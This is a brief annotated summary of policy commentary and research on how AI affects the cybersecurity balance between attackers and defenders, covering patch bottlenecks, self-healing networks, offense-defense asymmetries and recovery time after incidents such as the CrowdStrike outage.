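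*Beyond Model Restrictions*, a commentary from Aspen Digital, part of the US policy organization the Aspen Institute, concludes from Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws that finding flaws is no longer the constraint. It identifies the current limits as checking reports, the capacity of maintainers, and "patch absorption." This assumes that people and organizations will speed up much less than the models.

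The other Aspen Digital article presents evidence that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. It looks at whether threats, vulnerabilities and consequences are falling across the whole internet. Such averages can improve while the slowest owners fall further behind, because a few large companies now update a great many machines automatically. The trend also may not continue once attackers have much better tools for building exploits.

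Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a hypothetical self-healing network in which AI agents search all the software an organization runs and patch the vulnerabilities they find. This would bypass the maintainer and the vendor, and it would require new license terms because vendors now control when patches come out. Somebody would also have to accept liability when a homemade patch broke something. Each organization would have a slightly different version of the software, which could make later official updates harder to install. The article predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software that defenders can search for vulnerabilities but cannot reliably patch.

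Attackers would keep some advantages even if both sides had excellent tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine asymmetries in favor of each side. Those favoring the attacker include the defender's greater bureaucracy and need for reliability. An exploit that fails on one machine in five is still very useful, but a patch that broke that many would be a disaster. Lohn and Jackson suggest that AI could test patches more thoroughly, which would give administrators the confidence to install them sooner.

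In a CyberScoop op-ed, Ji and Lohn, both of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assume that some attacks will get through. They want the US government to measure how exposed its systems are, test them under attack, and shorten recovery time. Faster recovery would also make it much safer to send urgent fixes to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike's customers had been able to restore their machines remotely within an hour, the bad file would have caused only a short outage.
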